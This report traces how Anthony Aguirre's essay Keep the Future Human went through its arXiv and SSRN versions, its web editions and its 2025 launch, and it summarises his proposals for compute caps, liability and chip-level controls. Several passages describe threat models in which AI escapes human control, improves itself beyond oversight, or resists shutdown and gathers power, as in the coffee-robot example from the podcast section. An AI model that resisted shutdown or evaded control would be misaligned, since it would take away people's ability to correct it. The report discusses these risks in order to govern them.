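# How Anthony Aguirre's essay Keep the Future Human was published and distributed in 2025

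## What is Keep the Future Human, and where did the text come from?

*Keep the Future Human* is an essay that the physicist Anthony Aguirre released in March 2025. Aguirre argues against building artificial intelligence (AI) that is smarter than people, acts on its own and can take on almost any task. He wants developers to build powerful AI that stays under human control instead. The subtitle refers to closing "the Gates to AGI and Superintelligence", meaning AI at and beyond the top human level, and to what to build instead. The text is the third revision of a paper that Aguirre first posted under a different title in November 2023.

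Aguirre is a professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, where he has worked on the early universe, gravity and the foundations of quantum mechanics. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014, according to *Anthony Aguirre*, a speaker profile from Silicon Flatirons, a technology policy centre at the University of Colorado. He also helped create Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. He was FLI's executive director when the essay came out. By April 2026 FLI was calling him president and CEO, as in its *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). FLI's *Anthony Aguirre* page lists both titles.

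The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US non-profit that says it works to reduce extreme risks from transformative technologies. Aguirre described its history in an interview that Filan (2025) published on the podcast AXRP a month before the essay appeared. FLI began as a mostly academic group. It gave out the first grants for technical AI safety research in 2015 and brought researchers, companies and some policymakers together when they seldom met. Later it turned to policy, working on the European Union's AI Act and testifying in the US Congress. Its open letter of early 2023, which called for a pause in AI development, took it further into advocacy. Aguirre told Filan that the letter conflicted more directly with the major companies' aims than FLI's earlier positions on nuclear and autonomous weapons had. He posted the first version of the essay later in 2023.

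### The thesis and its terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed meaning. Aguirre uses the term for AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, at or above top human level. An autonomous system carries out long tasks with little human oversight. A general one handles many kinds of task, including some it wasn't trained for. An intelligent one, in this sense, matches human experts at the things it does best. Many existing systems have one of these properties. Self-driving cars are autonomous, and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, is expert, but both are narrow. Aguirre counts GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, as general but weak in autonomy and below expert level. He is concerned with systems that have all three properties.

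Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans, which Aguirre expects to follow AGI. Tool AI is his name for powerful AI that stays under human control and extends what people can do. Closing the gates means choosing, through law and limits on computing power, not to build AGI or superintelligence. He would allow developers to build such systems once they could guarantee that the systems were secure.

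The home page of the essay's website, *We must not build AI to replace humans*, lists four measures for closing the gates. Compute oversight is standard tracking and verification of the computing power used for AI. Compute caps are hard limits on that power, which governments would enforce through law and through the hardware itself. Enhanced liability would make developers of highly autonomous, general and capable AI strictly liable for the harm it does, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. Tiered safety and security standards would become stricter for developers as their systems became more capable and dangerous.

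### Four versions in sixteen months

Aguirre posted every version on arXiv, a server for preprints (papers that researchers make public without journal peer review). The number of notes roughly shows how the text grew. The counts below include only the notes before the conclusion.

| Version | Date | Title | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | November 2023 | *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* | 67 notes |
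| 3 | September 2024 | *Close the Gates: How we can keep the future human…* | 90 notes |
| 4 | March 2025 (PDF dated 5 March, posted 7 March) | *Keep the Future Human* | 153 notes, 62 pages |

Version 2, from early 2024, was a light revision with 73 notes. Aguirre added references to new reports from the think tanks RAND and CNAS on controlling AI through its chips. He also noted that the 2023 US executive order on AI already required developers to register very large models.

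The 2023 text is a warning. Aguirre (2023), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, wrote that humanity might soon cross a threshold irreversibly by creating "superhuman general-purpose AI", his term at the time. He expected people to lose control of such a system in one of four ways:

- Nobody knows how to make a powerful AI care about what people want, even if it understands what they want.
- An AI that did only good would have to disobey people who ordered harm. It would be benevolent, but humans would not be in charge of it.
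- People would hand decisions to a machine that made them better and faster, and would find it very hard to take them back.
- If one company or country did have a perfectly obedient superhuman AI, its rivals would see a threat to their existence and would try to seize or destroy it.

His remedy was a limit on computation, the part of the 2023 text that has lasted best. He chose computation because the amount used in training is a good guide to how capable a general AI system will be, and because it is easy to count. The specialised chips are also scarce and hard to make, and nearly all of them pass through a few firms, such as ASML, TSMC and NVIDIA.

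The plan has the same four steps, in the same order, in 2023 and 2025. The US government first asks companies to stop training runs above the limit. It then requires them to register large runs, and requires chip makers to build in a form of remote control, so that a big cluster of chips would need regular permission from an outside custodian to keep computing. Next, the United States, China and other countries that host advanced chip manufacturing set up an international agency to oversee the same system. Finally, the agency and its members agree on binding limits, which the agency can enforce by withholding permission to compute.

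In 2023 Aguirre left the computing limits as letters, N for training a model and M for running one. In 2025 he capped training at 10²⁷ FLOP and a running model at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer. Developers would have to register any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundredth of the cap. That ratio dates from 2023, and the 10²⁵ threshold was already in the September 2024 version.

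The pause proposed in 2023 was to last indefinitely. In 2025 Aguirre proposed that the United States urge other countries to take similar steps and signal that it might lift its own pause if they refused. He also replaced the new UN agency proposed in earlier drafts with an international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The first version mentioned only raising the cap. From version 2 onward, the agency could also lower it to make up for algorithms that get more out of the same computation, a problem Aguirre had acknowledged from the start.

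The 2025 version moved the detailed plan from the body of the essay to one of four appendices. Another appendix sets rules for counting computation. For example, if a small model learned from a large one, the computation used to train the large model would count toward the small model's total, so that a developer could not avoid the cap by copying.

The other two appendixes cover liability and safety tiers, which add a second safeguard to the proposal. Under the liability rules, building and running a highly general, capable and autonomous system would legally count as an "abnormally dangerous" activity. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence, and could face criminal penalties in the worst cases. Developers could avoid strict liability by showing that their system was weak, narrow or passive, that it used far less computation than the caps allow, or that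 it was provably safe.

A system's tier depends on how many of the three properties it has strongly. A system weak in all three faces no requirements. If one is strong, the developer might need official approval of a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough, before releasing it. If two are strong, the developer must register before training and pass independent audits before release. The developer of a system strong in all three, which is AGI, would need a government to approve a safety plan before training. Before release, the developer would have to guarantee that the risk of major harm stayed within set bounds and that the system had a kill switch nobody could remove. The strict prohibition in the 2025 essay applies to computation. Nobody could train or run a model above the compute caps until countries agreed to lift the caps. AGI below the caps would be legal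 if developers met the conditions for its tier, which Aguirre thinks they are far from doing.

The new version also has a more accessible layout. Keep the Future Human has ten chapters, preceded by an executive summary that takes about ten minutes to read. The chapters include background on how neural networks work and, near the end, a chapter on what to build instead of AGI. An interactive summary of the main points is available at a separate web address.

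In slides for a March 2024 talk on AI ethics, Aguirre (2024) used "superhuman general AI", "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" as names for the same thing. By a year later he had separated AGI from superintelligence and defined AGI by its three properties. This made his target more precise and let him say which systems were acceptable, since a system that lacked one of the three properties could be a tool.

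The titles moved in the same direction, from avoiding "an inhuman future" to "Keep the future human," which entered the subtitle in September 2024 and became the main title six months later. Both 2024 versions ended with a call not to develop superhuman general-purpose AI: "Not now, perhaps not ever." The 2025 essay ends with its own title instead. But the difference is partly one of emphasis. The 2023 text already had a section on how people could have most of AI's benefits without superhuman systems, by linking narrower programs that communicate in language humans can read. In 2025 Aguirre named that idea Tool AI and gave it a much larger share of the essay. He also kept most of the old conclusion, including its comparison of humanity's position with that of the Neanderthals.

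### Why a 2025 essay has a 2023 identifier

The first four digits of an arXiv identifier give the year and month when arXiv first received the paper, in this case 2311 for November 2023. A revision keeps the same number and changes only the version suffix, even if it has a new title and more than twice as many notes. Aguirre submitted *Keep the Future Human* as version 4 of the earlier paper rather than as a new paper, so it kept the old number.

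The same thing happened on SSRN, a preprint server used mostly in law and the social sciences. Aguirre opened the SSRN entry on 17 November 2023 and last revised it on 6 March 2025. Anyone who takes the year from the posting date will cite *Keep the Future Human* as Aguirre (2023), although the essay did not exist then. SSRN's suggested citation avoids this mistake by using the date of writing, 5 March 2025. The entry's download count can also mislead, because counting began with the earlier text.

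A wrong year matters more than usual here because it would imply that Aguirre proposed liability rules and safety tiers in 2023, more than a year before he added them to the paper. It would also make his figures for the caps look like a forecast from the year GPT-4 came out, although he had left them blank then. Readers can also be sent to the wrong text, because an arXiv link without a version suffix opens the newest one. Someone who follows a citation from early 2024 to *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* therefore finds a different essay. The site ar5iv, which converts arXiv papers into web pages, still shows the Aguirre text with its old title under the shared identifier. A citation that gives the version number and its date avoids these problems.

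### Whose essay is it?

Aguirre wrote the essay as an individual while running FLI, which campaigns on the same subject. In the acknowledgements of *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) writes that the opinions are his own and should not be taken as FLI's official position, "though they are compatible". The 2024 versions had the disclaimer without that last phrase, which he added in 2025 along with a pointer to FLI's official position.

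Speaking for FLI in the interview with Filan, a month before the essay, Aguirre called for mandatory licences for the most advanced AI systems, with stricter safety requirements as systems grow more powerful. He also wanted a pause in AGI development, and no superintelligence without something like provable guarantees of safety. The essay contains close counterparts to all of these proposals. It is more specific than the policy he described in the interview on two points, numerical caps on computation and strict liability for developers, neither of which he mentioned there.

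People close to FLI also read the manuscript. On the website, Aguirre thanks ten people for comments, including Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn. According to FLI's *Our people* page, Tegmark chairs its board and Tallinn sits on it. Aguirre also thanks Richard Mallah, who leads a policy group that FLI's sister organisation, the Future of Life Foundation, helped to start. The rest are Mark Brakel, Ben Eisenpress, Elyse Fulcher, Carlos Gutierrez, Anna Hehir, Emilia Javorsky and Jordan Scharnhorst. In the preprint, he adds Hamza Chaudhry to the list. He also thanks Tim Schrier for help with references, and Taylor Jones and Fulcher for improving the diagrams.

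FLI's name is also on the website, where the copyright line at the foot of the page reads "© Future of Life Institute 2025", directly below Aguirre's name as author. Corrections go to a staff address at FLI. The copyright line may cover the site more than the argument, but FLI did put its name and staff behind the essay without adopting it as its position. It is therefore accurate to call it "an essay by FLI's director, published with FLI's support", but not "FLI's proposal".

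Aguirre also changed what he wrote about AI use in the acknowledgements. In both 2024 versions, he stated that he had used no generative AI. For the 2025 essay, he reports limited use of Claude and ChatGPT for some editing and red-teaming (looking for weak points in a draft). He half-seriously rates the AI involvement at 3 out of 10 on a "well-established standard", then admits that no such standard exists and adds that there should be one.

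## In what forms can the essay be read, watched or heard?

*Keep the Future Human* has its own website, which presents the argument at different lengths. The home page takes a couple of minutes to read, the executive summary about ten, and the full essay two to three hours by Aguirre's estimate. Readers can also download the full text as a PDF or click through an interactive summary. There are also a launch video and podcast interviews about the essay.

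### The home page

The home page is a pitch in which Aguirre writes that unchecked development of smarter-than-human, autonomous, general-purpose AI "will almost inevitably lead to human replacement". He describes each of his four measures in one line and promises the benefits of AI without unacceptable risks. Below that are a short biography and endorsements from Brad Carson, a former US congressman and president of Americans for Responsible Innovation; Jaron Lanier, a virtual-reality pioneer; and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Russell's endorsement is the shortest summary of the essay on the site. He writes that creating AGI is suicidal, that people are doing it because they expect enormous benefits, and that they can get those benefits without it.

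The page suits someone deciding whether to read on. It has no figures and almost no evidence, so a reader who stops there will know what Aguirre wants but not why he thinks it would work.

### The full essay

On the opening page, Aguirre suggests how to read the ten chapters. Chapters 2 to 5 give background on AI systems, chapters 5 to 7 explain why AGI might arrive soon and what might happen then, and chapters 8 and 9 present the proposal. Someone who already knows how developers train neural networks can skip chapters 2 and 3 and still follow the argument.

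In the arXiv copy, chapters 7 to 9 take up about 30 of the 62 pages. They cover the dangers of AGI, how to avoid building it and what to build instead. A reader interested only in policy could read chapter 8 and the appendixes, which total about 14 pages.

Much of chapter 9, *Engineering the future*, has no counterpart in the shorter forms of Keep the Future Human. In it, Aguirre explains that keeping Tool AI under control would require people to stay central to important decisions. Any autonomous system would also need a guarantee, by which he means a probability of something happening and a reason to believe that figure. He describes harms Tool AI could still do, including impersonation, job losses, manipulation and help with chemical weapons, and suggests remedies such as a basic income and AI assistants with a duty to put their users' interests first. He proposes a US "Apollo project"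 for secure and controllable systems in place of a "Manhattan project" for AGI.

Aguirre is less sure here than elsewhere. His answer to whether society can manage such tools is "a clear...maybe". He also concedes that cures for diseases would take longer to arrive without AGI, and says this is a real drawback. In the executive summary, he warns only that Tool AI will be disruptive and assures readers that its risks are "risks we can govern".

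### The PDF

Every chapter page links to the same PDF, whose file name includes the date 5 March 2025. Readers can print it or read it offline, and its date and page numbers make it easier to cite than the web pages, which can change without notice. The arXiv copy is stamped 7 March.

The PDF has no search box or side menu, and it doesn't include any later corrections to the website. At least one of the website's chapter pages was edited after 5 March.

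### Two web editions

The essay has appeared on the site in two designs. The older one is a set of separate chapter pages with links to the previous and next chapter. The page for chapter 8, *How to not build AGI*, was created on 28 February 2025 and last modified on 11 March, according to its metadata. The February date is five days before the date on the PDF, but the public may not have been able to read the page then, because web editors often prepare pages before a site opens. The metadata don't record what changed in March.

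Julius Odai, a technologist, made the newer edition. Aguirre thanks him in the essay's *Acknowledgements* and describes him as a recent participant in the AI governance course run by BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches AI safety. Odai's edition looks like software documentation, with a search box, a side menu listing every chapter and, on each page, a list of its headings. It is the better choice for looking something up or moving between the proposal and its appendixes.

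Odai's edition has no launch date, but it probably appeared between June and October 2025, because search-index copies show Aguirre's older opening page in April and June and Odai's edition in October. The essay's main address now opens Aguirre's text in Odai's design, but the older pages still exist. The one for chapter 8 was still in a search index in November 2026, so a reader who arrives from a search engine may land in either edition.

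Odai seems to have redesigned the essay without revising it. A passage on mathematical proofs of safety in chapter 9 has the same wording in both editions. However, the notes are numbered differently. In the older edition they run continuously through the essay, so chapter 8 has notes 87 to 123 and chapter 9 starts at 124. In Odai's edition, the notes to chapter 9 start again at 1. Citations by note number therefore need to specify the edition.

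### The executive summary

The executive summary follows the essay's order, from how AI differs from other software, through the race to build AGI and its dangers, to the four measures and Tool AI. It suits a legislator or journalist who needs the whole argument.

In Keep The Future Human's *Executive summary*, Aguirre sorts the dangers into five groups:

- A few giant companies could absorb much of social and economic life.
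- Automation could upend jobs and the ways people find out what is true.
- More people could gain the means to make weapons of mass destruction.
- Major powers could go to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.
- AI could improve itself beyond anyone's control.

He adds that many of these dangers would remain even if researchers found out how to make AI reliably do what people want.

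In the summary, Aguirre also reports that expert forecasters gave AGI, by some definition, a 25% chance of arriving within one to two years and a 50% chance within two to five. He links to predictions on the forecasting site Metaculus. Those odds date from early 2025, so the one-to-two-year period ends in early 2027.

The summary has no notes, and Aguirre refers readers to the full document for the detailed specification of his proposal. These omissions matter most for the four measures.

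### The four measures at three lengths

Aguirre sets out the measures in full in chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human*, "How to not build AGI", and in the appendixes. The table compares this full version with the two shorter ones. A safe harbour is a condition that exempts a developer from strict liability.

| Measure | Home page | Executive summary | Chapter 8 and appendixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute oversight | Standard tracking and verification | Applies to both training and running models | Reports above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, with quarterly estimates first and cryptographic proof later |
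| Compute caps | Hard limits, through law and hardware | Reasons for limiting both power and speed, and a comparison with phone security | Caps of 10²⁷ FLOP and 10²⁰ FLOP per second, five kinds of chip control and a four-step plan |
| Enhanced liability | Strict liability for the most dangerous systems | Safe harbours for more limited systems | Five safe harbours, personal liability for executives and court orders to halt dangerous work |
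| Tiered standards | Requirements that rise with capability and risk | Safety guarantees before the most dangerous systems are built | Five tiers, with separate rules for training and release |

The shorter versions omit the numbers and don't explain which measures address which problem. The home page presents all four measures together as ways to prevent "uncontrolled AGI and superintelligence". In chapter 8, Aguirre handles the two separately. He wants to prohibit superintelligence, and he defines the limit as an amount of computation because a prohibition needs a clear line that inspectors can check.

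AGI is harder to define, and Aguirre calls a computing limit "a somewhat blunt tool" for it. Computation is only a rough guide to capability, and capability is only a rough guide to risk. Unless the cap were quite low, developers could stay under it and still build an AGI able to disrupt society. He therefore relies mainly on liability and regulation to prevent AGI. Legislators could clarify liability quickly, while regulation would take longer and industry would fight it. He thinks regulation must take over in the long run, because liability is the wrong tool for preventing very large-scale harm. Someone who read only the home page or the executive summary could easily think the caps alone would rule out AGI.

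The short versions also contain little about enforcement. In the executive summary Aguirre compares the chip controls to security features in modern phones and notes that only a handful of companies make the hardware. In chapter 8 he describes what the controls could do:

- A chip could have a known location and shut down if somebody moved it.
- It could connect only to approved chips, which would limit the size of a cluster.
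- It could stop after a licensed amount of computation until an authority renewed its permission.
- It could keep a model from running above a set speed.
- It could produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and computation that went into training a model.

The rules for counting computation appear only in Appendix A. The count covers every computation that could have affected a model's output, including training and data preparation, traced back to where a person significantly changed the input. It excludes trial models that developers discard based on human judgment. For the speed limit, the rate is the computation needed for the next output divided by the time between outputs. Few general readers need these rules, but they are necessary for checking whether a company has broken the cap.

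The executive summary, where Aguirre calls the approach practical and flexible, also leaves out his doubts. In chapter 8 he admits that the caps are far from a complete answer to governing AI. As chips get faster, the rules would apply to smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually to single processors. Better algorithms might even make the amount of computation largely irrelevant. He also expects objections about privacy and surveillance.

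Aguirre is even more confident on the home page, where he describes all four measures as "politically feasible", provided people act decisively today. In the executive summary, he says that political and social will is the "key missing ingredient". He begins Chapter 8 by supposing that a strong and widespread desire to stop already exists, then asks what governments could do with it. The proposal depends heavily on that assumption, which someone who read only the home page would hardly notice.

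### The interactive summary

Each page of the interactive summary briefly covers one question, mostly in lists, so the summary suits people who want to look into a particular point and don't need to follow the argument in order.

In *How can we ensure AI safety going forward?*, Aguirre describes a drawback of the caps that is missing from the executive summary. He warns that regulation based on computation "won't work forever", because cheaper and better hardware will make it hard to tell work on Tool AI from work that might produce AGI. He then compares existing safety methods with ones researchers still need. Developers can already train models on human feedback or a written set of principles, but they would need mathematical proofs to guarantee how a system will behave. Outside auditors can already review what a model produces, but predicting its failures would take a much deeper understanding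 of how it works. Developers already scan their software for weaknesses, and for the most powerful systems Aguirre would add a hardware switch that stops the system unless people keep approving its operation.

Another page, *Who's Involved?*, lists nine companies that Aguirre says have explicitly stated that they intend to develop AGI or superintelligence. Most entries give the company's leader, a statement of its aims and a recent model. The models include GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3, which date the list to early 2025. It is a useful record of the industry at that time, but it is now out of date.

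The entry for Anthropic fits the heading poorly. Aguirre notes that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, dislikes the term AGI and "did not explicitly say that he wants to build it". The company may have said that it wants to in its answers to an FLI survey, Aguirre's other named source, but the entry doesn't quote any. A second copy of Aguirre's *Who's Involved?* lists eight companies, omitting Safe Superintelligence, and its heading mentions only AGI. Aguirre or the site's staff probably added Safe Superintelligence later and widened the heading to fit it, though neither copy has a date.

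### Print, audio and translations

FLI promised a "limited-edition paperback copy" of the essay, along with clothing such as hoodies and baseball caps, to every prize-winner in a competition it ran in late 2025. The competition page, Keep The Future Human's *Creative Contest*, lists no publisher, ISBN, price or way to buy a copy. There were at most 20 prizes, although teams could share one, so a small private printing would probably have been enough. This is weak evidence for calling *Keep the Future Human* a published book, and "essay" remains the safer description.

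The website's menus list no audiobook or other narrated edition. The closest alternative is an interview, such as the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Keep the Future Human (with Anthony Aguirre)*. An interview lets listeners hear Aguirre explain his reasoning, but anyone who needs his exact wording, the notes or the rules in the appendixes will have to use the text. To hear the essay itself, people can use a text-to-speech program on the web pages or the PDF.

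The menus list no translations either. The contest organisers mentioned a possible special prize for an entry in English and at least one other language, but such an entry would have been a new work about the essay. Readers who don't know English would have to use machine translation, which is probably easier with the web pages than with the PDF.

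## How was the essay launched to the public and to policymakers?

FLI launched *Keep the Future Human* mainly through its own channels. In March 2025 it released a video about the essay, devoted a podcast episode to it and announced it in its newsletter. It also sponsored an event at the South by Southwest festival in Austin, Texas, where Aguirre spoke. Later that month he gave interviews to two outside podcasts, *Intelligent Machines* and *For Humanity*. There is much less evidence that the essay reached policymakers. The AI policy recommendations FLI sent to the White House that month don't cite it.

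### The launch month

Owned publicity is material FLI put out itself, paid publicity is space it bought, and independent publicity is what outsiders chose to make.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Kind of publicity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March | Date on the essay's PDF | Owned |
| 6 March | FLI releases the launch video | Owned |
| 9 March | Aguirre speaks at the Axios event at SXSW | Paid |
| 13 March | FLI Podcast episode, 81 minutes | Owned |
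| 14 March | FLI publishes its recommendations for the US AI Action Plan | Policy advice, with no mention of the essay |
| 19 March | *Intelligent Machines* interview | Independent |
| 19 March or later | FLI's March newsletter | Owned |
| 26 March | *For Humanity* interview, 107 minutes | Outside show, at FLI's request |

The launch is hard to date to a single day. The date on the PDF may only be the day Aguirre finished the essay. The Future of Life Institute released the launch video, *We Can't Stop AI* (2025), the day after the PDF's date, and Aguirre updated the preprints the same week. "Early March" is the safest date.

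The video's full title is "We Can't Stop AI – Here's What To Do Instead (Keep The Future Human)". The first half could mislead, because Aguirre does want to stop some AI. He objects to AGI and superintelligence, but he writes on the home page of Keep the Future Human that people can't prevent the use of AI systems and shouldn't try, since the benefits are so large. The title may attract viewers who think AI is unstoppable and would skip a video that asked them to stop it, but people who see only the title will read Aguirre's concession and not learn what he proposes.

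### The Axios event

Axios, a US news company, held its event on 9 March. Its report, *"AI is here to stay" and it can make lives better*, names FLI as the sponsor. Two Axios journalists, Alison Snyder and Erica Pandey, interviewed three guests: Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota; Sarah Bird, who runs responsible AI products at Microsoft; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Axios doesn't list Aguirre as an interviewee. His remarks appear at the end of the report, under the label "Content from sponsored segment".

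Aguirre told the audience that people could use AI tools to extend their abilities or build AGI that "makes us replaceable". He said almost every technology in history had been a tool, whereas AGI would be a competitor. This is the essay's central contrast, but the remarks Axios printed don't include the essay's title or any of its four measures.

In its March newsletter, *Recommendations for the AI Action Plan*, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) told subscribers that Aguirre "joined Axios for a talk at SXSW", without mentioning the sponsorship. The newsletter also included FLI's 14 March post, which promoted the video of his segment and didn't mention the sponsorship either. CSET's *Axios House SXSW* (2025) also says that Toner "joined Alison Snyder", but she was there for a journalist's interview. FLI's wording isn't false, but a subscriber could easily have thought that Axios had picked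 Aguirre as a guest in the same way.

FLI paid for Aguirre's slot, so it isn't evidence that Axios's journalists considered his argument newsworthy. The sponsorship doesn't seem to have won their agreement either. They took their headline from Rounds and ended their own part of the report by warning that talk of extreme outcomes can overwhelm people.

FLI posted the video of the segment on its website on 11 September 2025, under the title *Axios House SXSW*. A list of publicity sorted by posting date could therefore count the same appearance twice, once in March and once in September.

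### FLI's podcast, newsletter and action page

The FLI Podcast episode came out on 13 March. Its description repeats the home page's pitch almost word for word, but the Future of Life Institute's accompanying list of topics suggests a more demanding conversation. About 30 of the 81 minutes cover how governments could coordinate a slowdown, why they would need other countries, and how they could monitor training runs.

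The last ten of those minutes cover whether reasoning models undermine controls on computing power. These models work through a problem at length before they answer, so more of their computation happens after training. A cap on training alone would miss that computation, which is one reason the essay's separate cap on running models matters. Later, the conversation covers why alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want, wouldn't be enough.

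The Future of Life Institute (FLI) featured the essay in an issue of its newsletter, second after its AI Action Plan recommendations, with links to the full text, the interactive summary and the videos. The issue has no visible day of publication, but it includes the *Intelligent Machines* interview, so FLI can't have sent it before 19 March. FLI said the newsletter had more than 44,000 subscribers, though the number who opened the email or followed a link to the essay could be much smaller.

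In the same issue, FLI reported that *Hard Fork*, a *New York Times* podcast, and a Politico newsletter had covered the recommendations. These reports do not count as press coverage of the essay.

FLI also promoted the essay on *Protect what's human*, an undated page for people who want to take action. The page describes *Keep the Future Human* as Aguirre's latest essay, so FLI probably wrote the entry before he published his next one, *Control Inversion*. The entry appears under the heading "Our plan to keep humans in control". Readers who found the essay there would have had good reason to think it was FLI's plan, although Aguirre's disclaimer that he speaks for himself is the better guide to its formal status.

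In the essay's last chapter, *The choice before us*, Aguirre asks readers to join him "in calling for a human future" but doesn't say whom to contact or what to ask for. On the action page, FLI offered email alerts for moments when public pressure might matter, provided images and text to share on social media, and suggested questioning AI companies about their safety scores.

### Two outside interviews

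Aguirre was the guest on episode 811 of *Intelligent Machines*, *Flippin' the Bird* (2025), a podcast from the technology network TWiT hosted by Leo Laporte, Jeff Jarvis and Paris Martineau. TWiT dates the episode 19 March, though at least one podcast directory lists it under 20 March. On 21 March, TWiT posted a written account, *Beyond Tool AI*, which it labels "AI-created, human-edited". AI summaries can misquote people or tidy up an argument, so the recording is a more reliable source for exact wording.

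According to the written account, Aguirre put the chance of autonomous general intelligence at nearly 100% if research continued on its current path. He said developers already had the techniques, and pointed to self-driving cars and game-playing systems as examples of autonomy in narrow fields. Martineau challenged his confidence that technology companies could build superintelligence. Aguirre answered that they were putting more money and talent into it than had gone into any other project in history, and that AI was improving on every measure. The improvement is better evidence that the companies will succeed than the spending, which shows only how hard they are trying.

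Laporte asked why such a system would threaten people. Aguirre first described how little developers understand their own systems, which they can't program line by line or reliably predict. He then used an example from Stuart Russell, one of the essay's endorsers: a robot that has to fetch coffee will resist being switched off, because then it couldn't fetch the coffee. Aguirre argued that a system with almost any goal similarly has reasons to protect itself and to gather resources and power, and that it gets harder to control as it becomes faster and more capable.

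Laporte also raised the Manhattan Project, whose scientists built the atomic bomb partly because they feared Nazi Germany would build one first. Aguirre said there was no comparable enemy in AI and that people "could easily not build these things". He is more cautious about political will in the essay.

TWiT doesn't say who proposed the interview, so FLI may have asked for it, as organisations promoting something often do. The programme was independent in that TWiT controlled the questions and the editing. Its hosts were also a sceptical audience. In the show notes for the same episode, TWiT introduced the journalist Kevin Roose's column "Why I'm Feeling the A.G.I." as "Kevin Roose joins the AGI cult".

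Aguirre got a friendlier reception on *For Humanity*, a podcast that John Sherman, a former journalist, hosts to warn the public that AI could cause human extinction. My Podcast Data's directory page *Explore every episode of the podcast For Humanity* dates the interview, episode 62, to 26 March. Sherman writes in his notes that FLI "reached out" to ask whether Aguirre could come on to promote his campaign. He calls the campaign "incredible work" and says the conversation covered the four measures in some detail. He lists a book and an essay as separate parts of the campaign, but gives no publisher or title for the book.

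The hardest questions were about money. Sherman pointed out that FLI had received more than $650 million in cryptocurrency from one donor in 2021 and asked what it was waiting for. Sherman then asked Aguirre for $10 million for media projects, predicting that six months of work could get people across America talking about AI risk at dinner. There is no indication in the notes that FLI paid for the episode, but the episode is weaker evidence of outside interest than *Intelligent Machines* because FLI asked for the booking and Sherman already shared its cause.

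### The endorsements

The three endorsements on the home page seem to be aimed at different readers. Brad Carson, a former congressman, uses language familiar to policymakers. He says the essay offers a path that "drives innovation and scientific progress" while protecting national security and public safety, a description unlikely to alarm a legislator who worries about holding back American companies.

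Russell's blunt claim that creating AGI is suicidal would frighten off some of the same legislators, but it carries more weight with researchers and with readers who want to know whether a serious computer scientist shares Aguirre's fears. The site lists him as a professor at Berkeley and director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Jaron Lanier addresses general readers with "If you care about people, read it." The site introduces him as a computer scientist, composer and author.

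Lanier also calls the essay "the most actionable approach to AI", the closest any of the three comes to judging its policy proposals. None of them mentions compute caps, strict liability or the other measures. The endorsements show that three well-known people publicly backed the essay on its website, but not that Carson, for example, would vote for a compute cap.

### What is known about policymakers

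Aguirre wants governments to set the limits, so legislators and officials are his most important readers. The only endorser on the home page with experience in Congress is Carson, who works to influence policy but had already left Congress and could no longer vote on it.

Rounds was a serving senator, but the link to the essay is weak. Pandey interviewed Rounds at the event FLI sponsored, and Axios doesn't report that the senator received, read or discussed the essay, so it would be wrong to describe the interview as engagement with it, let alone support. Rounds said that "AI is here to stay" and that the job was to manage it and take the opportunities. With the right investment, Rounds thought, AI could probably help cure cancer within five years. Aguirre concedes in the essay that giving up AGI would delay cures, so a politician with that hope might find his proposal hard to accept. Sponsoring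 an event with a senator on the programme may still have helped FLI make contacts.

FLI had ways to reach Congress directly. In the interview with Filan a month before the launch, Aguirre said that FLI staff had already taken part in several sessions there, including some of the hearings associated with Senator Chuck Schumer. FLI's March newsletter doesn't mention any briefing or testimony about the essay, or any copies sent to legislators, though FLI might not have publicised private meetings. A claim that FLI briefed Congress on *Keep the Future Human* would need better evidence, such as a hearing record or a legislator's own account.

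### The AI Action Plan recommendations

FLI's best-documented approach to the US government that month was its response to a call for ideas for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, a document separate from the essay. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had issued the call in February, with a deadline of 15 March, according to Just Security, a law and policy website. FLI published its response on 14 March. Jason Van Beek, its chief government affairs officer, wrote it. He had advised John Thune, by then the Senate majority leader, for 20 years.

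*Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (Van Beek, 2025) doesn't cite Aguirre's essay in the text or the footnotes. Van Beek lists access dates of 6 and 9 March for two of his sources, after the essay came out, so he could have cited it. For chip controls he cites a 2024 report by James Petrie and colleagues, although Aguirre, his own director, had just published a plan that relies on such controls.

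The two documents still have a good deal in common.

| Subject | Van Beek's recommendations | Aguirre's essay |
|---|---|---|
| What to halt | Future systems that could escape human control | Any model above the compute caps |
| How to draw the line | No test or number | 10²⁷ FLOP for training, 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running |
| Off-switches | Required in all advanced AI | Required before the release of any AGI |
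| Chip controls | Licences that need regular renewal, and location checks | Much the same |
| Liability | No strict liability | Strict liability for the most dangerous systems |
| Other countries | Export controls against adversaries | An international agency with binding limits |

Van Beek calls his moratorium "targeted". It would cover systems that can improve or copy themselves, and would give the government time to develop safeguards. Its main weakness is that somebody would have to decide which systems could escape control, and a company could always argue that its own could not. Aguirre's caps avoid that dispute because inspectors can count computation. But Van Beek's moratorium targets the danger itself, so it could apply to a small, efficient model that stayed below the caps. Aguirre would have to handle such a model through liability and safety tiers.

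Van Beek's proposal comes closest to Aguirre's on chip controls. Van Beek wants the government to license large clusters of advanced chips, with the same renewable permissions and location checks that Aguirre describes. Aguirre would use these controls to hold every developer to the caps, including American companies, while Van Beek would use them mainly to keep the most powerful American models away from foreign adversaries.

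Van Beek also asks for less on AGI. He names it only in a section on jobs, where he warns that it could replace whole categories of work and proposes that the Secretary of Labor track the losses state by state. He doesn't use the term Tool AI or set out a general alternative to AGI.

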